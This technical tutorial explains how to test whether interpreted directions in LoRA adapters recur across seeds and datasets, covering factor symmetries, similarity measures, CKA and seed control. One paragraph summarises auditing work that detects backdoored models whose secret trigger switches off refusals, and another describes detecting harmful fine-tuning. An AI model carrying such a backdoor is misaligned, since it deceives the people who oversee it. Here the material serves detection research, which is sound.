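# Retraining LoRA adapters to test whether an interpreted direction recurs across seeds and datasets

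## What an adapter direction is and what retraining can show

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller, more specific dataset. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively few computing resources. It leaves the network's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction that is added to them. Researchers who want to know what fine-tuning did to a language model often study this correction. They pick out a direction in it, look at which pieces of text line up with that direction, and give it a meaning such as "caution" or "mathematical notation". The obvious check is to retrain the correction with a different random seed or different data and see whether the direction comes back. The result is hard to interpret because two LoRA corrections can have almost the same effects even when their numbers are almost completely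 different, and they can also share directions that don't come from the training data.

### LoRA and its two factors

A layer of a network multiplies its input, a vector x, by a weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W instead and trained only an addition to it,

ΔW = sBA,

so that the layer's output becomes Wx + sBAx. This trained addition is the LoRA adapter. For a layer of width d, the input factor A has r rows and d columns, and the output factor B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and it is far smaller than d; s is a fixed scale. A compresses the input into r numbers, and B turns those r numbers into a change in the output. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice even in GPT-3, where d is 12,288. With r = 4 on two kinds of attention matrix, the file to store for each new task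 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so the first training step changes only B. Later steps may not have to change A much either. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) froze A at its random values, trained only B, and got performance similar to ordinary LoRA's.

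A toy case with d = 3, r = 2 and s = 1 shows the arithmetic. Suppose training ends with these factors:

```
      1  0                              1  0  2
B  =  0  1      A  =  1  0  2     BA =  0  1  1
      1  1            0  1  1           1  1  3
```

These are not the only factors that give this update. For any invertible r × r matrix C, BA = (BC)(C⁻¹A), because C and its inverse cancel in the middle. Take C with rows (1, 2) and (0, −1), which happens to be its own inverse:

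```
       1   2                1   2   4
BC  =  0  -1      C⁻¹A  =   0  -1  -1
       1   1
```

The product is the same ΔW, so the two adapters give the same output for every input. But the second column of B has changed from (0, 1, 1) to (2, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to it. Someone who interpreted "column 2" in each adapter would get two unrelated interpretations of the same model. *GPart* (2026) states the general rule: a quantity that changes under this substitution is a property of the representation, not of the adapter.

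Training from an ordinary random start does not select a privileged C. Rotating the r rows of the starting A among themselves and training with plain gradient descent gives a correspondingly rotated B and exactly the same ΔW. The rotated start is as probable as the original, so column 5 of B in one run does not naturally correspond to column 5 in another. (Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each entry separately, so the rotation no longer carries through exactly, but reordering the components or flipping their signs still leaves the result unchanged.) *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) therefore allows component-by-component interpretation only when the training method breaks this symmetry.

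At rank 1 the difficulty nearly disappears. C is then a single number c, which multiplies B's only column and divides A's only row. The line along which each vector lies is fixed, and only the joint sign and scale are free. At higher ranks the individual vectors can change direction, but *LoRA-Muon* (2026) contains a short proof that the space spanned by each factor is the same for every choice of C. In the toy case, both versions of B span the same plane.

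### Four things called a direction

An adapter direction is any vector or subspace that someone extracts from an adapter and interprets. The term covers at least four different objects, and a claim about one does not carry over to the others.

The simplest adapter direction is a column of B or, on the input side, a row of A. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) interpreted directions of this kind at rank 1, where such interpretations are safest. They trained a rank-1 adapter on all layers of the open-weight chat model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. It has 448 components, one per modified matrix. Each component produces one number per token, the projection of the matrix's input onto that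 component's row of A. Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages on which each number was highest and had a language model describe what the passages shared. One component responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics. By this test, the components had one clear meaning about as often as the model's ordinary neurons do. However, all the interpretations come from one trained adapter, and attempts to steer the model with the directions were inconclusive.

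Above rank 1, people usually use singular vectors. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes ΔW as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where the u's are output directions perpendicular to each other, the v's are input directions that are likewise perpendicular, and each σ is the strength of its term. In the toy case, the two strengths are about 4.12 and 1.03, and the leading output direction is about (0.52, 0.29, 0.81), whichever pair of factors one starts from. *GPart* notes that this form is unique if no two strengths are equal, except that the signs of each u and its v can be flipped together. When two strengths are nearly equal, a slight change in training can still mix their vectors.

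Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used singular vectors to audit released models for hidden behaviour. They hold that the top singular vectors of the weight difference correspond to newly acquired behaviours. For each layer, they took the top 20 vectors from each of two matrices, tracked how closely the model's activations aligned with each vector, and flagged any token whose alignment fell outside the range seen so far. On models with a backdoor, a secret trigger that switches off refusals, the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered completions with under 1 per cent false alarms. They also identified training emphases in commercial chat models, including emoji use and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the leading singular direction of each matrix. Across 56 test models with implanted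 behaviours, this worked far better than earlier methods when the training data were synthetic documents but hardly worked when they were chat transcripts, so a high singular value alone does not establish what a direction means.

A third usage treats the whole update as one direction by flattening ΔW into a single vector and taking cosines between adapters. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports average cosines of this kind between Qwen3-8B adapters, 0.463 for a set trained on knowledge reasoning and 0.245 for a set trained on agentic search. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) concatenates the raw entries of A and B instead, which saves memory, but treats the resulting cosine only as supporting evidence because rescaling the factors changes it. The two factor pairs in the toy case are the same adapter, yet the cosine between their raw entries is 0.49.

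The activation shift, finally, is the difference between a component's output with the adapter and without it. It depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, measured it for rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B, at 40 tokens, some from the training data and some from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 shifts nearly all lay along one line, so in effect the adapter added a fixed vector to whatever passed through the layer. For a model trained to make safe choices, the words nearest that vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

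### What the control tests

Each of these readings starts from a trained adapter, which is partly a product of chance in its training run. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how large this chance effect can be. They mapped which internal features of the model Qwen3-1.7B are active together, before and after LoRA fine-tuning, and scored the distance between maps from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning moved the map by 0.057 to 0.061, while two fine-tuned models that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. A description of what one run changed will therefore include much that another run would not repeat.

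The control tests whether a direction recurs, meaning that it reappears in independently retrained adapters above a stated reference level. Hu and colleagues included a comparison across seeds in the original LoRA paper, but changing the seed can change several factors at once. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an account of a competition entry, a new seed changed the starting weights, the order of the data, the dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) and the state of the random number generator. The comparison was still informative, because scores had seemed to improve steadily with more training data under the original seed, but the averages over three new seeds were flat. For an adapter direction, it helps to vary these factors separately, because recurrence means something different in each case.

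| What changes | What stays | If the direction returns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Data, labels, data order | It does not depend on one random draw of A |
| Data order | Starting weights, data, labels | It does not depend on one sequence of examples |
| Labels, by scrambling | Inputs and training recipe | Correct labels are not needed to produce it |
| Dataset, for an unrelated one | Base model and training recipe | The original dataset's content is not needed to produce it |

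A direction with the claimed meaning should recur when the adapter is retrained with new starting weights and a new data order. If the claim is that the direction was learned from the labels, it should fade when they are scrambled. If the claim concerns one dataset's content, the direction should be absent after training on another dataset. Null adapters are trained in the same way as the originals, except that their data lacks the information under study. *Personality in weight space*, a project with 134 adapters for personality traits, used two sets of null adapters. One set was trained on shuffled preference labels, and the other on intact datasets assigned to the wrong traits. Adapters in the second set still learned real content, so a pattern that is equally strong in that set is not evidence that the trait names are correct.

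### Two ways to misread the result

A direction can recur across retraining runs and still be an artifact. Chen and colleagues give an example from outside LoRA's geometry. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, they found that a small share of internal features received a very large share of the connections in their map. An analyst who had only that model would have attributed this concentration to reinforcement learning, and would have found it again with every retraining. But the base model, which had seen no reinforcement learning, was equally concentrated, with 1 per cent of its active features receiving 42.7 per cent of the weight.

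A direction read from a LoRA adapter's A matrix can recur across training runs simply because the experimenter reused the starting weights. When Zhu and colleagues trained adapters for unrelated tasks from the same initial A, the trained A matrices came out similar.

It is also a mistake to dismiss a real effect because its coordinates fail to recur. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large multimodal model to predict people's brain responses to films, and repeated the training with 15 seeds. The average cosine between two seeds' updates was only 0.026, but the changes that the adapters made to the predictions correlated at 0.934 across seeds. Agreement between seeds rose through the network, from 0.151 for the output change of a single module to 0.355 after one full layer and 0.860 at the layer from which the predictions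 are computed. The updates are nearly perpendicular regardless of what they compute, because every row of ΔW is a linear combination of the rows of A, each seed draws a new A, and A changes little in training. Even identical gradients would give a cosine of only about r/d.

Changing the seed can move the solution in activation space too, so comparing activations alone may not be enough. Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA, as fixed additions to the activations, and different seeds gave vectors with low cosines to each other for the same task. Failing to detect a shift also doesn't show that training changed nothing. The models that Chen and colleagues trained with light reinforcement learning were no further from the base than from one another, although the training had improved accuracy on held-out problems. They call this a non-detection, which seems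 right.

### Why recurrence is support and not proof

Recurrence shows that something the runs share produces the direction. Runs with different seeds still share the base model, the text format, the optimiser, the adapted layers, and every incidental regularity of the dataset. An interpretation attributes the direction to one of these factors, but the direction would also recur if another of them produced it.

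Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives even odds to two hypotheses, that a direction encodes caution and that any fine-tuning on chat-formatted text would produce it. If the direction has a 0.9 probability of recurring under a new seed on the caution hypothesis and 0.8 on the chat-format hypothesis, a successful replication moves the odds only from 1:1 to 9:8. Suppose the analyst then trains null adapters on the same chats with scrambled labels, and the direction does not appear. If that outcome had a probability of 0.9 on the caution hypothesis and only 0.1 on the chat-format hypothesis, the odds rise to about 10:1, with almost all of the evidence coming from the null adapters.

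A direction that training reliably produces may still not do what its name implies. In Chen and colleagues' most reproducible result, fine-tuning shifted the map of co-active features well beyond the variation between reruns, and did so again on a second base model. Intervening on the features involved had, on average, 12 times the effect of intervening on a matched random set, so these features did matter to the computation. But the test of whether their role was specific to the fine-tuned model gave reversed results at two of three settings and failed a validity check at the third. Chen and colleagues kept the claim that fine-tuning reproducibly displaces the structure but dropped the claim that it changes the mechanism.

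## Choosing a similarity measure

The choice of similarity measure can decide the result of a recurrence test. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained 150 adapters on the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each of 150 Wikipedia articles, and compared every pair in two ways. The cosine between whole updates averaged 0.0066, which on its own would suggest that the adapters were unrelated. But the overlap between the subspaces that the updates write to averaged 0.155, about three times what random subspaces would give. The results differ because the adapters partly shared output directions but paired them with different input directions, and only the cosine depends on the pairing.

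### Cosines between single vectors

The cosine between two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Stretching either vector does not change it. The absolute cosine drops the sign, so flipping a vector does not change that either.

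Whether to use the signed or absolute cosine depends on whether the sign means anything. The sign of an activation shift does, because shifts towards and away from "cautious" are opposite findings, and the absolute cosine would count them as a match. A singular vector on its own has an arbitrary sign, so a cosine of −0.9 between two runs is as good a match as 0.9. But an output vector u and its input vector v can only be flipped together, so if just one of them is reversed in the second run, the component has the opposite effect. Multiplying the signed cosine of the u's by the signed cosine of the v's gives a negative number in that case and a positive one if both or neither are reversed.

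Cosines are easiest to misread when they come from a search for the best match. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters on the model Gemma-2-9B and extracted 16,384 directions from their activation shifts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many rarely active directions. He then compared each one with the most similar of 16,384 directions already known from the base model. The best match had an average cosine of about 0.071, which he described as slightly above the roughly zero expected of random vectors. Zero is the expected value for a single random pair, but the best of 16,384 random candidates in 3,584 dimensions would score about 0.067, so the search accounts for nearly all of the apparent alignment. A recurrence test that looks for the best match among an adapter's r columns, or across its layers, inflates the cosine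 in the same way, so its chance level has to come from an identical search.

### Cosines between whole updates

The inner product of two updates, ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing it by the two norms gives the update cosine:

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ / (‖ΔW₁‖ ‖ΔW₂‖).

The similarity measure is the same for every choice of C, and it does not change when an update is multiplied by a positive constant. Reversing the sign of one update reverses the sign of the similarity.

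Computing it from the full matrices would be expensive, but the small factors are enough. Write tr for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ∘ for multiplication entry by entry. Then:

```
<ΔWi, ΔWj> = tr( ΔWiᵀ ΔWj )
           = si sj tr( Aiᵀ Biᵀ Bj Aj )
           = si sj tr( (Biᵀ Bj)(Aj Aiᵀ) )
           = si sj × sum of all entries of (Biᵀ Bj) ∘ (Ai Ajᵀ)
```

The third line moves Aᵢᵀ from the front to the back, which never changes a trace. The fourth uses the fact that tr(MN) is the sum of the products of matching entries in M and Nᵀ. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the trace form and sums it over all modified matrices. *ReGRA* (2026) gives the entry-by-entry form and obtains the norms by applying it to an adapter and itself, so the whole cosine can be computed from the LoRA factors.

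For a square layer of width 4,096 and two rank-8 adapters, the factored route takes about 524,000 multiplications, while building both updates and comparing them takes about 285 million. The memory saving is just as important. *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo*, a technical page from the personality-trait project, describes 134 rank-64 adapters with 248 modified matrices each. The adapter files take up about 70 gigabytes, and the full updates would be many times larger. With the factored formula, the project computed exact cosines for every pair without building any full update. The project also tested an approximation that takes less computation. It multiplies each update on both sides by fixed random matrices and keeps a 32 × 32 summary per module. Its cosines correlated with the exact ones at 0.9996.

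A small example shows what goes wrong when an analyst compares the factors directly. Take two adapters with s = 1:

```
       1  0                              0  1
B1  =  0  1    A1  =  1  0  0     B2  =  1  0    A2  =  0  1  0
       0  0           0  1  0            0  0           1  0  0
```

Adapter 2 is adapter 1 with its two components listed in the other order. No entry is nonzero in both adapters, so the cosine between their raw entries is 0, and an analyst using it would conclude that nothing had recurred. The factored formula correctly gives an update cosine of 1. B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ both have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the inner product is 2, and each squared norm is also 2.

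Comparing raw factors can also produce a false match. Suppose adapter 3 combines B₂ with A₁. It swaps the two input coordinates, whereas adapter 1 leaves them in place. The update cosine is 0, because B₁ᵀB₂ has only off-diagonal entries and A₁A₁ᵀ has only diagonal ones. The raw cosine is 0.5, and it rises to 0.9 if the shared A is three times as large. Much the same happens when two real runs start from the same A.

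Ignoring the free choice of C also worsens results on real adapters. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict an adapter's score on a set of school science questions from its weights alone. The two methods that accounted for this choice reached rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.95, while three networks that read the raw factors reached only 0.71 to 0.75. In a second test, finding adapters trained for the same task, plain cosine between raw weights scored 35.7 out of 100 and W2T scored 65.7. That gap overstates the case against the raw cosine, because W2T is a trained network and the cosine is not, and the cosine did better on the mathematics adapters.

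W2T begins by converting each adapter to a canonical form, and this step is useful well beyond W2T, because it yields the singular vectors of ΔW without building ΔW:

1. Write B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular unit vectors and each R is an r × r matrix (a QR decomposition).
2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of M, giving M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
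4. The output directions of BA are the columns of Q_B Û, the input directions are the columns of Q_A V̂, and the strengths are on the diagonal of Σ. Multiply the strengths by s.

The number of operations grows with (d_out + d_in)r² + r³ rather than d_out × d_in × r, where d_out and d_in are the layer's output and input widths. The result is the same for every choice of C, apart from sign flips and ties.

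The canonical form also explains why update cosines are often small. Pulici and colleagues write the inner product as a sum over pairs of components, one from each adapter. Each pair contributes the product of its two strengths, the cosine between its output directions, and the cosine between its input directions. If the output directions have a cosine of 0.5 and the input directions 0.02, the pair contributes 0.01 times the product of its strengths. A low update cosine is therefore weak evidence against recurrence when the runs began with different random A matrices, as in Ying and colleagues' brain-response models.

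The measure preserves direction and sign well. Bao and colleagues built a score from inner products between an unknown update and reference updates with known training aims. They tested it on adapters trained on the same harmful prompts, some with compliant answers and others with refusals. The score ranked a compliance-trained adapter above a refusal-trained one in about 99 per cent of comparisons.

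### Principal angles and subspace overlap

If individual columns have no fixed identity, one can compare the spaces they span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. To compute them, replace each set of columns with perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace, place these in matrices U and V, and take the singular values of UᵀV:

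cos θᵢ = σᵢ(UᵀV).

*JIVEAdapter* (2026) includes a proof of this result, which goes back to Björck and Golub in 1973. Changing the basis of either subspace does not change the angles, so they are the same for any choice of C. They also do not depend on the strengths or signs of the directions.

Subspace overlap condenses the angles into one number, the average squared cosine:

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / r = (cos² θ₁ + … + cos² θᵣ) / r,

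where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose one adapter's B spans the first two coordinate axes of a three-dimensional space and another's has columns (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Making the second pair perpendicular and of unit length gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71). The singular values of UᵀV are 1 and 0.71, the angles are 0 and 45 degrees, and the overlap is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. An analyst who only scaled the columns to unit length would get 0.83. The angle of 0 degrees is no discovery, incidentally, since any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line.

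Published overlaps use different scales. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) uses the average squared cosine, while Pulici and colleagues take its square root. For a single pair of subspaces, an overlap three times the chance level on the square-root scale is nine times the chance level on the squared scale. When the subspaces have different dimensions, Hu and colleagues divide by the smaller dimension, so the overlap is 1 whenever one subspace contains the other. Their appendix also converts a standard subspace distance D into the overlap, but the printed formula, (1 − D²)/p, should be 1 − D²/p, where p is the smaller dimension.

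Angles are misleading without a chance baseline. Prasanth K also compared 256-dimensional subspaces of his two sets of directions and found a mean principal angle of about 74 degrees. Two random subspaces of those dimensions would average about 77 degrees, so his were slightly closer than chance, though he took the result as rigorous confirmation that they were separate.

Overlap has a further blind spot, which is that two adapters can use identical directions to do different things. The toy adapters make this plain:

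| Adapter 1 compared with | Raw-factor cosine | Update cosine | Output-side overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 2, the same update with its components reordered | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adapter 3, the same directions paired differently | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Adapter 1 with the sign of A reversed | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Overlap doesn't depend on sign, so an adapter that makes a model more cautious and one that makes it less cautious could have an overlap of 1. A high overlap supports the claim that training reuses certain directions, but a claim about how training changes the model along them also needs a signed measure.

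Overlap doesn't account for strength, so a direction that barely affects the model counts as much as the leading one. *LoRA-X* (2025) describes a version that gives more weight to directions with larger singular values, but notes that an adapter can also enhance features with very small singular values, which the weighting would hide. For recurrence tests, the weights should come from the singular values of ΔW, because the singular values of B alone depend on C.

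### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares activations instead of weights. Run both models on the same n inputs and store their activations as the rows of matrices X and Y. Subtract each column's mean, then compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes centered kernel alignment (CKA) as the cosine between two tables, each listing how similar one model's activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Adding a constant vector to all of a model's activations, rescaling them or rotating them does not change it.

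CKA's invariance to rotation made it popular for comparing networks trained from scratch, whose internal coordinates need not match. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that CKA could match corresponding layers of networks with different seeds when several other measures could not. But adapters on the same frozen base model write into the same coordinates, so the retraining test should check whether a direction recurs in the same place, which CKA cannot show. If the second run rotated every activation shift into a perpendicular subspace, CKA would still be 1.

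Centring also hides constant shifts. Wang and colleagues' adapters, for example, in effect added a fixed vector to a layer's activations. If one such adapter adds v and another adds −v, subtracting the means removes both vectors, and the CKA between the two models' activations at that layer is 1, even though the shifts are opposite. For shifts of this kind, the signed cosine between the two runs' average shifts is a much better measure.

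Where CKA is suitable, it should compare activation shifts, meaning the differences between the adapted and base models' activations, because the full activations consist largely of what the base model already computes. Prasanth K does this and equates the shift with BAx, which is exact for one module's output on a given input. In later layers, the shift also includes the effects of earlier adapters and the base model's response to them.

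A few high-variance components can dominate a CKA score. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a component's influence on CKA grows with the square of its variance. In the extreme case where one component dominates each model's activations, CKA becomes the squared cosine between those two components (*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, 2022). Using too few inputs also inflates CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* recommends a debiased version when activations have far more dimensions than there are inputs. Debiasing reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, because CKA has no unbiased estimator (*Centered Kernel Distance*, 2026).

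Low CKA values are ambiguous too. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can drive CKA to zero.

### The seed test in the 2021 LoRA paper

Hu and colleagues used subspace overlap to study how many directions an adapter needs. They trained adapters on the query and value matrices in GPT-3's attention layers, which move information between tokens. For the main comparison, they decomposed each A from layer 48 of 96 into singular vectors and computed the overlap between the top i directions of one adapter and the top j of another for many values of i and j.

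Hu and colleagues first compared adapters of rank 8 and rank 64. In both the query and the value updates, the two adapters shared a one-dimensional subspace with an overlap above 0.5, while the remaining directions had little in common. They inferred that the top directions were useful and the others might be mostly noise from training. The task results fit this inference, since with both matrices adapted, accuracy at turning English questions into database queries was 73.4 per cent at rank 1 and 73.5 per cent at rank 64.

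The second comparison used two rank-64 runs with different seeds. The runs again shared some leading directions, more in the query update than in the value update. Two random Gaussian matrices, included as a control, shared none. The query update also seemed to need more directions in practice, since accuracy on the same task rose from 68.8 per cent at rank 1 to 70.5 per cent at rank 4 when only the query matrix was adapted. Hu and colleagues repeated both comparisons at layers 1, 32, 64 and 96 and reported that the conclusion held.

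This is good evidence that the leading directions do not depend on one particular seed, but it does not establish what they represent. Both runs used the same data, and the Gaussian control matrices were untrained, so the comparison cannot be used to tell whether a direction is specific to the task or would appear after any fine-tuning of GPT-3.

Another weakness of the method is that multiplying one row of A by ten and dividing the matching column of B by ten can move that row's direction to the top of the list, even though the model is unchanged. Only the space spanned by all the rows of A is unaffected by this rescaling. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) avoids the problem by taking the input directions from the singular vectors of ΔW. Its score can also compare any k directions of one update with the top k of another,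 so it can find a leading direction that has dropped to a lower position.

### Choices that change the answer

**Input side or output side.** Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on classification and on summarisation with different starting weights. The A matrices had little similarity across runs and the B matrices had more, whether or not the runs used the same task. The test should compare the A side for a claim about which inputs activate a component, and the B side for a claim about what the component adds to the output. Recurrence is easier to find on the B side, but it need not be specific to the training data, since Ban and Ji also found it between runs on different tasks.

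The measured overlap depends on how many directions are compared. This could explain why Ban and Ji seem to contradict Hu and colleagues, who found shared directions on the A side. Ban and Ji compared whole subspaces, while Hu and colleagues compared the top few directions. If two rank-64 adapters share their top direction exactly, and the other 63 directions of one are perpendicular to those of the other, the overlap is 1 for the top direction alone and 1/64, or 0.016, for the full subspaces. The two studies also used different models and data, so the number of directions may not be the whole explanation. An analyst should fix that number before seeing the results, or report the overlap for the full range.

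Two LoRA updates can be compared with one global cosine or with an average of cosines over layers. The global cosine adds up the inner products of all modules before dividing, so modules with large updates dominate. Suppose one module has an update of norm 10 in both runs and a cosine of 0.9, and nine others have norm 1 and a cosine of 0. The global cosine is 90/109, or 0.83, and the average over modules is 0.09. Pulici and colleagues report the average, which describes the typical layer, and warn that it could hide agreement in a few strong modules. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* instead weights each module's overlap by the size of its update.

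Choosing the best layers after seeing the scores also biases the result. Pulici and colleagues measured how well distances between adapters tracked differences between the articles' contents. The correlation was 0.242 over all layers and 0.318 over the eight best. When they chose the layers using half the adapters and tested them on the other half, the correlation was 0.296.

Adapters trained from one base model on one text format may share a large component unrelated to the differences under study, which is a reason to consider subtracting the mean update before comparing them. Suppose each update is the sum of the same vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular to each other. Every pair of updates then has a cosine similarity of 0.9, even though the individual parts are unrelated.

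Subtracting the average update from each adapter's update removes the part they share, and this can be done using only the table of inner products. The calculation subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry, then adds the mean of the whole table. The personality-trait project uses this for its principal component analysis. For its labelled comparisons, it runs each test on the raw cosines and again after removing the strongest shared direction, and it bases its claims on the second version. Removing the mean does not always matter. When Pulici and colleagues picked the nearest of 120 adapters for each of 30 new articles, it changed the chosen adapters' recall of facts by only 0.003 (confidence interval −0.050 to 0.054).

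Subtracting the mean also changes the cosine expected between unrelated adapters. If the individual parts of p adapters are unrelated and equally long, the cosine after centring is −1/(p − 1) rather than 0. This is a negligible −0.008 for 134 adapters, but −0.5 for three. With only two adapters, the cosine is −1 whatever they learned, so the method is unusable.

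## Separating shared starting weights from data order

Two adapters can score highly on these measures because they learned the same thing, or because they started from the same random A matrix. Changing the seed is the usual way to rule out a shared A, but the seed often also controls the order of the training examples, and in some scripts it doesn't control A at all.

### What the seed controls

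A seed fixes the sequence of a program's random draws. If a script sets one seed at the top and passes the same number to the training loop, changing that number changes LoRA's initial A matrix, the data order and any dropout together.

persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters* describes a test of this kind. Four rank-4 adapters make the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more neurotic, and the runs share their 450 training examples and differ only in the seed. Their average cosine with each other is about 0.12, compared with about 0.03 for adapters trained in the opposite direction. The developers conclude that the four are independent solutions. However, the 0.12 could come from new A matrices, a new data order or both. If order alone did it, the direction would be a fragile product of the training sequence. If new A matrices did it, the adapters might still do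 the same thing.

Starting weights and data order can be controlled separately with a few lines of code. The documentation for Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a common training tool, lists a `seed` and a separate `data_seed` for the order of examples, which follows `seed` if `data_seed` is not set. Neither setting changes an A matrix that already exists when the Trainer starts. In a forum thread, *Fixing the random seed in the Trainer does not produce the same results across runs*, a user trained a classifier twice with seed 123 and got first-epoch losses of 0.5179 and 0.5190. The user's code had drawn random weights for the model's last layer before the Trainer set its seed.

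LoRA's A is exposed to the same problem. In Hugging Face's PEFT library, the function `get_peft_model` creates the adapter and by default draws A at random, according to the library's LoRA documentation. If a script calls that function without setting a seed first, A differs between runs that log the same seed. If the script always sets seed 0 before the call and then varies only the Trainer's seed, A is identical in runs that log different seeds. This order of operations avoids both problems:

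```
set_seed(start_seed)                        # controls A
model = get_peft_model(base, lora_config)   # draws A, sets B to zero
args  = TrainingArguments(seed=run_seed,    # dropout and the like
                          data_seed=order_seed)
trainer = Trainer(model, args, ...)
```

Saving A before the first step and comparing it between runs is still worthwhile, because equal seeds do not guarantee equal matrices. The generator fills the matrices one after another, so adding a module or changing the rank changes every later draw. Different seeds can also give essentially the same start. This happens with PEFT's PiSSA initialization, which computes both factors from the singular vectors of the pretrained weights, so reseeding cannot test whether a direction depends on the starting weights.

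### The two-by-two design

The basic design crosses two choices: whether a pair of runs starts from the same A, and whether it trains on the same data.

| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| **Same start** | Effect of data order alone | Agreement that a shared A produces without shared content |
| **Different start** | Whether a direction recurs without a shared A | What any fine-tuning of this base model has in common |

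Runs with the same starting weights and the same data need different data orders, because otherwise they would differ only through dropout and hardware rounding. When the starting weights differ, the data order can stay fixed to isolate the effect of A's starting values, or change too for a stricter test.

Comparisons should stay within a row or a column. A difference between the two cells in a row comes from the data, since they share a starting condition, and the two cells in a column differ only in that condition. A diagonal comparison mixes the two effects and can give absurd results, as the personality adapters below show.

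### How a shared start creates false agreement

Two runs with the same starting weights have identical A matrices at step zero, so comparing them gives a perfect score before any training. Training removes very little of this agreement. Suppose each run moves A by 10 per cent of its norm, in directions perpendicular to A and to each other. The cosine between the trained matrices is then 1/(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.99, even though the runs learned nothing in common on the input side.

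Starting two runs from the same A can make the input-side singular vectors of ΔW = BA look similar even if the runs learned different things. Every input direction of BA is a combination of A's rows, so if A barely moves during training, both runs' input directions lie in nearly the same r-dimensional subspace. If both updates have rank r, their input-side overlap is then close to 1, however much their B matrices differ. Individual directions also look more alike by chance, because two random unit vectors have an average squared cosine of 1/r inside that subspace, compared with 1/d in the full d-dimensional input space. For r = 8 and d = 4,096, the root-mean-square cosine rises from 0.016 to 0.35.

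The update cosine is less vulnerable to shared starting weights. When the rows of a random A have many entries, they are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal norms, so AAᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The factored formula then reduces to the ordinary cosine between the two B matrices, which is near zero when they are unrelated.

B itself depends on the start in a more limited way. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. Because B starts at zero, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives

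B = −ηs GAᵀ and ΔW = −ηs² GAᵀA.

The columns of B are combinations of the columns of G, which depends on the data and the base model, while the rows of ΔW are combinations of the rows of the random A. Retraining from a new A should therefore replace the input directions but keep much of the output subspace, if G is concentrated in a few directions. Adam's rescaling and later steps complicate this, but experiments on trained adapters show roughly the same pattern.

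### Do similar A matrices contain shared knowledge?

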